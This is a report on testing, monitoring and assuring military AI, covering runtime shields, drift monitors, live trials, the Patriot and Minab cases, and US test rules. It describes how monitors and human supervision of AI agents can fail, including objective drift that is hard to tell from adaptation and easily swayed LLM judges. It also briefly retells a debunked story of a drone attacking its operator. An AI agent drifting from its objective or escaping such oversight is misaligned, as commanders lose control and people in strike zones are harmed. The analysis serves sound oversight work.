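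The formal guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.9995 per step, and the system would probably get stuck much more often. The guarantee also assumes that the true confusion rates lie within the measured ranges. Those ranges account for a small sample, but if all the labelled pictures were taken in summer, the true rates in snow could fall outside them.

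### Backup controllers and the cost of using them

When a system has no permitted action, runtime assurance provides a simpler controller to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the common Simplex design, in which a monitor switches control from the complex, unverified controller to a verified backup when a violation is imminent. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

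The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. With the speed and turning time used in the simulated search for a violation, and no wind, the drone must begin its turn at least 540 metres from the hospital. A monitor that checks once a second must therefore switch whenever it finds the drone within 550 metres.

Verifying the backup in advance is not always possible. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In such designs, the software keeps the last path it found safe and returns to it if a new command fails the check. In a simulated case study, this method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

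DARPA accepts that monitoring and recovery keep a system safe, but objects that frequent use of the fallback "compromises the ability to accomplish the mission". If the drone must search 40 cells and the monitor has a 1% chance of sending it home in each cell, it will complete 67% of its missions. If the chance is 5%, it will complete 13%. An enemy who discovers what triggers the fallback can use that trigger to keep drones away from whatever they want to hide.

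This objection is part of DARPA's case for ANSR, which aims to make the learned part fail less often so that the backup is rarely needed. The objection leaves the case for having a backup intact, but it means that a safety record alone is weak evidence of a system's usefulness, because a drone that always turns back will never break the keep-out rule. Testers also need to report how often the backup took over and how many missions succeeded.

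### How test evidence ages

Test results describe a system as it was on the day of the test. Engineers can spot a later update to the detector by comparing version numbers. Changes caused by memory are harder to track because a system that stores what it has seen can behave differently while its software stays the same.

Richard and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over inherits both what the agent observed and what it inferred, with nothing to distinguish them. The stored inferences did not exist during testing, but they affect what the agent does next. Because the software has not changed, the usual procedures do not require a retest. Wiping the memory would restore the tested condition but remove the ability the navy wanted.

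Correcting a memory can be difficult too. If a hospital moves, an operator can change its position on the drone's map, but a stored summary or another drone's copy may still contain the old position. Richard and colleagues report that current designs often fail to apply corrections to every copy.

Testers can look for the effects of memory by changing one stored item at a time while keeping everything else the same. If removing "cell 12 was empty" makes the drone search cell 12 first, that memory was affecting its route. To trace changes like this in service, the software must record the source of each item when storing it. Richard and colleagues say few systems do this.

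### Detecting drift

A change in behaviour means little until testers know how much the behaviour normally varies. Richard and colleagues suggest running the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. The spread of the results is the baseline with which monitoring software can compare later behaviour.

For example, suppose the drone's shield normally blocks at least one action on 2% of missions. If the army reviews missions in groups of 100 and raises an alarm when seven or more had a blocked action, about 0.4% of groups will trigger a false alarm by chance. If the true rate rises to 8%, about 70% of groups will trigger the alarm. These figures assume that missions are independent, so a week of bad weather could cause more false alarms than this.

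A fall in the rate of blocked actions can also be a warning, because a shield that relies on the detector will block fewer actions if the detector stops recognising hospitals. The army would need to compare the detector's reports with a surveyed map to tell an improvement from a dangerous failure.

Some monitors update their baseline continuously to reduce false alarms. Richard and colleagues warn that this can hide a slow decline, because each slightly worse week becomes part of the baseline. They recommend keeping a fixed reference as well.

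One such reference is a frozen copy of the approved system, including its original memory. Engineers periodically give it a sample of inputs from real missions and compare its decisions with those of the system in service. Differences beyond normal variation suggest that memory or updates have changed the system's behaviour. These differences do not show which version is right, since the one in service may have learned something useful. The comparison can also miss distribution shift completely. For example, if snow prevents both versions from recognising hospitals, their decisions will still match.

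### Approvals that expire

If evidence can become outdated, an approval based on it should have an end date or a list of events that cancel it. An army might approve the search drone for 90 days and require a new decision after a detector update, a change to the rules, the first snowfall or an alarm from the drift monitor. Someone must also have the authority to ground the drones when one of these events occurs.

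Richard and colleagues discuss several such arrangements. Changes in behaviour could trigger a new approval process, modelled on practice in aviation and nuclear power. A change plan, like those for medical devices in the United States, could authorise certain small updates in advance. Engineers could also freeze the parts that choose actions and let only the others adapt, which would limit retesting.

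Armed forces have more experience with backup controllers than with these newer methods. Auto GCAS is in service on US F-16s, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns a related technique, control barrier functions, on VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight research. These functions adjust commands as an aircraft nears a safety limit. Auto GCAS is only a partial precedent for the search drone, because it compares the aircraft's path with stored terrain data and does not have to recognise a hospital in a picture.

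US military agencies helped pay for the shielding experiments by Alshiekh's and Anderson's teams, but the tasks were games and simulated control problems. Health care, finance and industry use drift monitoring, mostly to track input data and accuracy. For military AI agents, behavioural baselines, frozen copies and expiring approvals are still mostly proposals. Richard and colleagues write that many of the methods they discuss exist only in preprints and that nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions. They say a main unsolved problem is setting the threshold for how much a system's behaviour must change before an army should retest it, restore an earlier version or withdraw it.

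## Live trials and the record of fielded systems

Armed forces have little experience with drift monitors or expiring approvals, but they have used automated weapons and vehicles for decades, and part of the record is public. A live trial includes conditions that simulator developers have to guess, such as glare on a lens or an operator who has been awake for twenty hours. If the army lets its own soldiers hide the trucks from the search drone, they may find hiding places that nobody thought to simulate.

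Live trials are scarce because each one needs a range, a crew and a machine that may be lost. Armed forces also keep many results secret so that enemies don't learn what works. Hardly any public case involves a system described as neuro-symbolic, though ANSR's planned live exercise may add one. The better-known cases involve a learned model that pilots a fighter, drone boats of undisclosed design, a missile battery that followed written rules, and a targeting platform that combines databases with learned models.

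### A learned pilot in a real fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used machine learning to produce software agents that fly dogfights, so its trials tested learned behaviour rather than written rules. The agents first flew simulated F-16s. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded them into the X-62A, a research F-16 also known as VISTA, in early December 2022 for several flights over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

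The team increased the risk in steps. The X-62A flew defensively until the team had some confidence in its safety, and then began to attack. Its opponent was an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the jets made nose-to-nose passes and came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit could switch between agents or take over the flying, though they never had to take over.

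The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (DefenseScoop, 2024). By the formula for a clean record, 21 flights without a takeover give an upper limit of about 13% on the chance of needing one per flight. That limit is optimistic because the team changed nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. If each change restarts the count, the final version may have flown only a few times. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 flights without a takeover, or more than a century at about two flights a month.

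Takeovers are also a rough measure of performance, because pilots would have no need to take over from an agent that flew safely but fought badly. The Air Force would not say whether the human or the AI won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Edwards Air Force Base presents the dogfights as proof that aircraft can safely use non-deterministic AI, which may respond differently to the same situation. The dogfights show this only for flights with two pilots aboard, a protection an uncrewed fighter would lack. Because the pilots never had to intervene, the flights also provide little evidence of what would follow a serious mistake.

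Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in VISTA's front seat in May 2024, as the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* describes. His flight was more a show of official confidence than a test. The stepwise approach is more useful to other testers. They could start by keeping the search drone at least 1,000 metres from the mock hospital, then reduce that distance towards 500 metres as the flights went well.

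### Collisions in drone-boat trials

In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California to showcase the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. According to Reuters, which obtained videos, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed, then hitting a wave and riding up.

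Weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat's captain ended up in the water, according to StratNews Global's *US Navy’s Drone Fleet To Counter China Faces Major Setbacks*. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) adds that the support boat capsized.

These accidents are hard to assign to a single layer. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists software faults, communication failures and human error, and points to a need for better coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. The collision happened because one boat stopped and the other failed to avoid it. The glitch may explain why the first boat stopped. The second boat would need a different repair depending on whether its sensors missed a low grey hull,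 its planner ignored the hull, or an operator's command to stop arrived late.

Earlier tests could probably have covered the situation, if not the exact fault. A moving boat meeting a stationary one is among the easiest scenarios to simulate, and any pairwise test plan that listed "other vessel stopped" as a setting would have included it. Without the test records, an outsider can't tell whether the makers left this case out or the boats passed it in simulation and then failed at sea.

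Towing is easier to overlook because it happens before or after a mission and may be left off the list of missions to test. One safeguard would be a rule that blocks all engine commands while the boat is under tow. The rule wouldn't depend on a learned concept, because the crew could activate it with a switch.

Calling these accidents "AI failures" overstates what they show about learned systems. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the boats as AI systems because they navigate and make decisions autonomously, but an autopilot built entirely from written rules could do that too, and ordinary code can also stall an engine. The accidents are better evidence that combining software, boats and operators creates problems that a test of one boat may miss.

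A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", according to The Independent. It is better to discover such faults in trials than in a war. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which builds dozens of boats a month, so many finished boats may already have a design fault by the time a trial reveals it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

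In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classified radar objects, such as aircraft or ballistic missiles, using criteria written by engineers. These criteria were not learned from data, so this case concerns only the symbolic side. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot. FlightGlobal (2004) also describes a third incident, in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft.

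The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one of the lost aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in the 30 days of war there were only nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

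Suppose the software recognises every missile but also labels a small share of friendly flights as missiles. The table shows what share of its missile alarms would be real in Iraq and in a hypothetical heavy attack with 100 missiles and 100 friendly flights.

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms in Iraq | Alarms that are real, Iraq | Alarms that are real, heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
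| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% | 99.99% |

In the heavy attack, an operator who trusted every alarm would nearly always be right. In Iraq, with 1 flight in 1,000 mislabelled, more than four alarms in five would come from friendly aircraft. The same rules can therefore suit one war and be dangerous in another, even if the error rate per flight stays the same.

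Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. The Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate of wrongful firings per observation may have been below one in a million. Testers would have needed about three million observations without a wrongful firing to show in advance that the rate was that low. The misclassification rate was probably higher, since a battery did not necessarily fire at every aircraft it misclassified.

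The army had already seen one of Patriot's main weaknesses without such a campaign. Patriot identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them. The Board found that this identification system performed very poorly in Iraq and that the same problem had appeared in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

A battery also had little outside information to correct a wrong label. The Board described links between air-defence systems as inadequate and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training, but more control helps only if operators have information with which to judge the label. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator who sees a missile icon has much the same problem as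 the search drone's operator, who sees only the label "truck".

A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board's findings confirmed that the system had performed as designed. If he was right, Patriot would have passed verification against its design and still failed validation in the war where it was used. The accidents were hard to explain even though the system followed written rules, and the Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Investigators need both the rule and its inputs to reconstruct a decision, so the search drone should record every reported hospital position along with the action that followed.

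### AI-aided targeting in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, as Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains. Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests how. It works with Anthropic's language model, Claude. Maven is therefore a mixed system, and would probably count as neuro-symbolic under the broadest definition.

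O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Most of what is known about the AI's role comes from unnamed officials, and their accounts have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. By September, US media were reporting that investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI, according to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

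Several accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven then included it among the recommended targets. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. CCTV reported that a US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

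If this is right, the wrong concept came from a database rather than a neural network. The label may have been correct when somebody first entered it. Zheng and colleagues want an interface to specify, among other things, how long an observation stays valid, and this case shows why. A rule that withheld any target whose last check was too old would need only the date of that check, not image recognition.

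Accounts conflict on whether Maven gave such a warning. According to CCTV, some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. But CNN's sources said that the target-development platform did contain alerts, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

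The staff may have relied on a function that Maven did not have, or officials may have overridden one that worked. Both could be true if the alerts covered only some records. A tester would investigate the first possibility by asking users what they believe the system checks, and the second by giving them stale targets under time pressure and counting how many they approve.

US forces selected targets under considerable time pressure. They reportedly selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before Maven, according to Just Security. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams could have worked in parallel and prepared some targets earlier. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the school site. None of its reporting suggested that the software ordered or carried out the strike. Witnesses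 at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon has drawn a much more favourable conclusion from the war. Stanley (2026), its chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that the approach behind Maven was "being validated in real time". He cited four times as many users, eight times as much daily data consumption and faster targeting. Those figures measure use and speed. Validation would require checking afterwards how many recommended targets were what the records described.

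Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Even for the Minab strike, more than four months passed without military leaders ordering the standard intelligence review that would help explain it, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

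### Failures without a count of missions

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the missions that went well as well as the failures. The 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 22% per exercise if the California collision was the only one in 20 comparable exercises, and about 0.24% if it was the only one in 2,000. Patriot is unusual because the Board published the number of friendly flights. O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month of the war in Iran, but nobody can calculate an error rate without a count of the mistaken ones.

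The public cases are also a poor sample, because armed forces have reasons to announce successful trials and reporters look for accidents. The Air Force announced that its AI had flown a dogfight but did not release the result. The boat collision became public through videos that Reuters obtained. Congress may not know much more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in Iran.

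Some widely repeated cases never happened. In 2023, a story spread that a US Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a simulation because the operator was stopping it from completing its mission. The Air Force said that nobody had run such a simulation and that the officer who told the story had been describing a thought experiment.

Later analysis can also overturn reported successes. After the 1991 Gulf War, congressional and independent analysts concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud missile it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The claim for 2003 has better support, because other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements well enough for the Defense Science Board to count them as successes. The board judged the ninth a probable success.

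Even a well-documented accident does not show whether automation made such accidents more common. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that no AI was involved and that investigators blamed human error. To find out whether Maven improves on older methods, the military would need to compare how often each selects a wrong target under similar conditions and at similar speed.

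Past cases are more useful for designing test scenarios, which does not require a failure rate. The army could give the search drone an outdated map that marks a hospital as a barracks, let another drone stall in its path, or send it over a valley with thousands of civilian trucks and only one military truck.

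## Reviews of military test practice and the official rules

Official rules determine which tests an army must run, who checks the results and who may skip a step. They therefore affect whether anyone tests the search drone with an outdated map before it flies in a war.

### What the rules ask for

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. Scharre led the group that drafted the original in 2012, and in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) he describes the January 2023 version as the first major update since then.

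The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by "realistic" testing during development and in operational trials. The tests must reflect real operating conditions and an enemy who adapts. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. If developers change a weapon after its first operational test, they must test it again and repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything.

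On paper, that covers much of what could go wrong with the drone, including the shuttling near a hospital and the red cross on a fuel depot. But the directive requires only "sufficient confidence" and doesn't specify a failure rate, so an official who wanted a rate below 1 in 1,000 and one who wanted 1 in a million could both say they were following it.

It is also unclear whether the directive applies to the search drone. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and the drone only finds trucks and sends their positions to the artillery. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the drone's detector under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller update to the definitions.

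Highly autonomous weapons that can kill also need a review by senior officials. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders can't tell how often the review has taken place, or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

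US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users, which rules out a trial flown only by the manufacturer's engineers. A Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, applies operational testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebooks for developmental testing list emergent behaviour among the areas where testing is critical, but their advice is not binding.

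Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists as the ministry's directive on dependable AI. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, so it would apply to a British search drone even if the drone were not classed as a weapon.

### The case for fielding sooner

The US directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, to keep pace with AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September.

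The memorandum's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego warned the Pentagon against any revision that shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force. A yearly review could help testers if it adds lessons from recent failures, but it could hurt them if each round removes a test because it is considered slow.

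Congress also added some checks in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Law & AI lists the provisions on waivers for autonomous weapons and on a framework for assessing AI models among the act's notable parts.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee the tests. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation supervises the armed services' operational tests and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 people to about 45, and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee important programmes.

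The services still run their own operational tests, but the order reduced the number of independent people who can question the results. A service that has already spent hundreds of millions on a weapon has an obvious interest in seeing it pass.

Delay also causes casualties, which is a serious argument for speed. Suppose foot patrols now search the valley and lose one soldier in every 200 searches. It would take about ten months to fly the 2,995 failure-free flights needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Patrols making the same number of searches in that time would lose about 15 soldiers.

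Slow testing can also produce outdated evidence. If the enemy changes the camouflage on its trucks every three months, most of the data from a ten-month test campaign will describe trucks that no longer look that way. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who contrasted a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat". *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that a new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to address the same problem of technology changing faster than the military can buy it.

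Hegseth went further in a January speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Testing is the main way to estimate those impacts. In the valley, the case for skipping the ten months of testing depends on how often the untested drone would miss a truck or fly over a hospital, and nobody knows that before the flights. An army in a hurry could still start with searches where a mistake would do little harm, keep the artillery link switched off, and count those flights as evidence of how well the drone searches.

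### Ten Pentagon projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report examined how far the Pentagon follows its own guidance on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for making AI safe and trustworthy. The guidance consists mainly of a 2021 memorandum with six tenets and a 2022 plan that turned them into 64 lines of effort.

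The tenets are looser than Directive 3000.09. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says they call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that they came in a memo rather than a binding instruction.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

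| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether anyone would | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 |

These answers describe paperwork and plans, so a project with an oversight body may still have a bad detector. The fourth row is the most worrying for a system that will face an enemy in service, though some projects were at an early stage, and it is reasonable not to have settled on monitoring for a prototype. The fifth row is ambiguous, because the four teams that identified no risks may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard as the other six.

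The survey covered ten projects, less than 3% of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned that the results do not generalise. Officials described their own projects, which probably makes the results look better than an outside inspection would. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy to make the department an "AI first" force, so it can't show the strategy's effects.

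Two individual responses bear directly on verification. The Marine Corps reported that tools for Responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. For the search drone, a supplier could partly solve that problem by letting the army score the detector's concepts.

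GAO found that the department had too few people to help projects with such problems. Only three of ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026, and officials thought more hiring was unlikely during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR. GAO notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and field AI sooner, so by the Pentagon's own reasoning, the delay may slow adoption.

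### What 240 test practices take for granted

Richard and colleagues studied AI agents in military command and control, and examined what a project's test results would show if it followed all the guidance. Such an agent pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, and usually has memory and can use other software as tools.

One review screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, including safety, security and human-machine teaming, and ranged from tests of single components to monitoring in service.

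For each method, Richard and colleagues then identified what it assumes about the system under test. They kept only the assumptions that the method's description stated or directly implied, which left eight. They compared these with seven properties of agents, including persistent memory, a growing set of tools and the freedom to choose sources, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

They think the argument is the part of an assurance case that fails, rather than the claim or the evidence. Suppose an agent completes 500 exercises without a serious error. The claim may be clear and the 500 results accurate, but the case lacks a reason to expect that the agent will behave the same way in a war next month, when it has two months of memories and a new database. Such tests can satisfy every item on a checklist and still give a commander little information about the fielded system.

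Richard and colleagues excluded narrow rule-based systems, classical machine learning, and language models that produce a single answer and have no memory. The search drone has a fixed detector and three rules, so it would probably fall outside their study. But the assumptions come from general test methods, so we can still ask which of them hold less well for the drone.

| Group | Assumption | The search drone | Where the strain arises |
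|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The rules sort neatly, but one hospital roof does not stand for all others | Any neuro-symbolic system |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | The camera is fixed, but the route affects what it sees | Mainly agents that choose their sources |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | One map and one radio link | Agents that gain tools |
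| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Flights on one day share the weather | Any system, but agents more |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Broadly true until the drone carries records between missions | Systems with memory |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Only people edit the rules | Agents that set their own subgoals |
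| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | The shuttling near a hospital | Any neuro-symbolic system |
| Supervisability | An operator can notice and stop bad behaviour | The operator may see only the label "truck" | Any system that relies on approval, but agents more |

A simple drone therefore avoids most of the stability problems, provided that it keeps nothing from one mission to the next and nobody retrains it. It still has the two that matter most to the neuro-symbolic idea. Its neural half has no clearly defined classes to sample, and the whole system can be faulty even when each half is correct.

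Agents make sorting behaviour much harder, because even their symbolic actions are hard to sort. In an example from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. The difference between them lies in the surrounding plan, so a tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the first.

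The assumption about inputs fails in a less obvious way. A tester might give an agent the same task in good and bad radio conditions and find that it does worse in bad ones. If the agent responded to the bad radio by consulting other databases, two things changed at once, and the tester can't tell which one caused the worse result. The drone has a milder version of this problem, because snow that hides one truck may change the drone's route and therefore every later picture.

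An agent's connections to other systems can change without anyone modifying the agent. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition in which a new nation, with its own rules of engagement, joins the shared system. The list of connected systems that testers certified is then out of date, and so is the understanding of which nation is responsible for which decision.

A shifting objective is the hardest of these to detect from outside the system. If an agent moves a bridge to the top of its list, it may have received new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the list looks the same in both cases. According to Richard and colleagues, current testing has no accepted criterion for telling useful adaptation from drift, though researchers have proposed several measures.

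Supervisability depends on people as much as software. An operator needs a fair idea of what the system is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time. If an agent makes 600 recommendations in an eight-hour watch, one officer working without a break has 48 seconds for each. Studies that Richard and colleagues cite found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people slower to recover when it fails. Explanations sometimes make people rely on a system too much, so adding an explanation to the drone's "truck" label would need its own test.

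They did not assess how to restore this last assumption. Doing so would require experiments with human operators, and those experiments need a stable system that the operators can learn. This leaves a large gap, because many promises about military AI depend on a person being able to overrule it.

### Claims a tester might still support

Richard and colleagues think that people testing agents could still support narrower claims if newer methods mature, and set out ten of them. The general approach is to replace "this system is safe" with statements that somebody could check.

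One kind of claim applies only to a limited mission. For the drone, the claim might be that the keep-out rule holds in daylight, without snow, in valleys where surveyors have mapped the hospitals. Makers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, then sample tests from that range. The method works less well for military systems, because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the declared range.

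Another kind of test covers the agent's steps as well as its result. An agent can produce a sensible supply plan after reading the wrong database, and a tester who grades only the plan will miss the error. Checking every step by hand takes too long, so some researchers have a second language model grade the record of the steps.

Automated judges save labour but can be unreliable. In the first benchmark that compared them with experts, no judge did well on every kind of task. Rewording the grading instructions can change a judge's verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to decide which runs a person should examine, but not to certify a system.

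Some claims can rely on rules that software enforces as the system runs, like the drone's approval rule. For an agent, the software checks each request to another program before letting it through. A precise limit like "send nothing without approval" is easy to enforce this way, but a program cannot check a broad goal like "support the attack".

Because an agent's behaviour varies, compliance with some rules can be guaranteed only with some probability. That guarantee weakens as the number of tasks grows, as it does for shields that allow for perception errors. A claim about an agent should therefore include how much its behaviour varies from run to run. Any remaining uncertainty should have an expiry date and someone responsible for it.

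The review is limited to public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Experienced range crews also know things that aren't written in any manual. Richard and colleagues interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal relationships, and ran no experiments.

The finding that agents strain all eight assumptions is less surprising than it sounds, because the review's method was to record how a property of agents violates each one. The review did not measure the size of any violation, so a strained assumption might make a test result slightly optimistic or worthless. It still gives testers a good list of places to look.

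### What Agent Network would have to show

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in the announcement. Directive 3000.09 may not apply to Agent Network under the current definitions, because the system advises commanders and does not fire weapons. Whether the Pentagon keeps its promise would then depend on other rules and on what evidence it decides to collect.

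Testing only the underlying language model would not be enough. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model from the agent, which adds memory and tools, and from the deployed system, which adds other agents, operators and their organisation. Even model testing is unsettled, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026.

A broad claim that Agent Network gives good advice would be very hard to support. A narrower claim might be that it never offers a commander a target unless somebody has checked the site within the past 30 days. Knowing whether that is true would be useful after Minab, where several accounts blame an outdated record.

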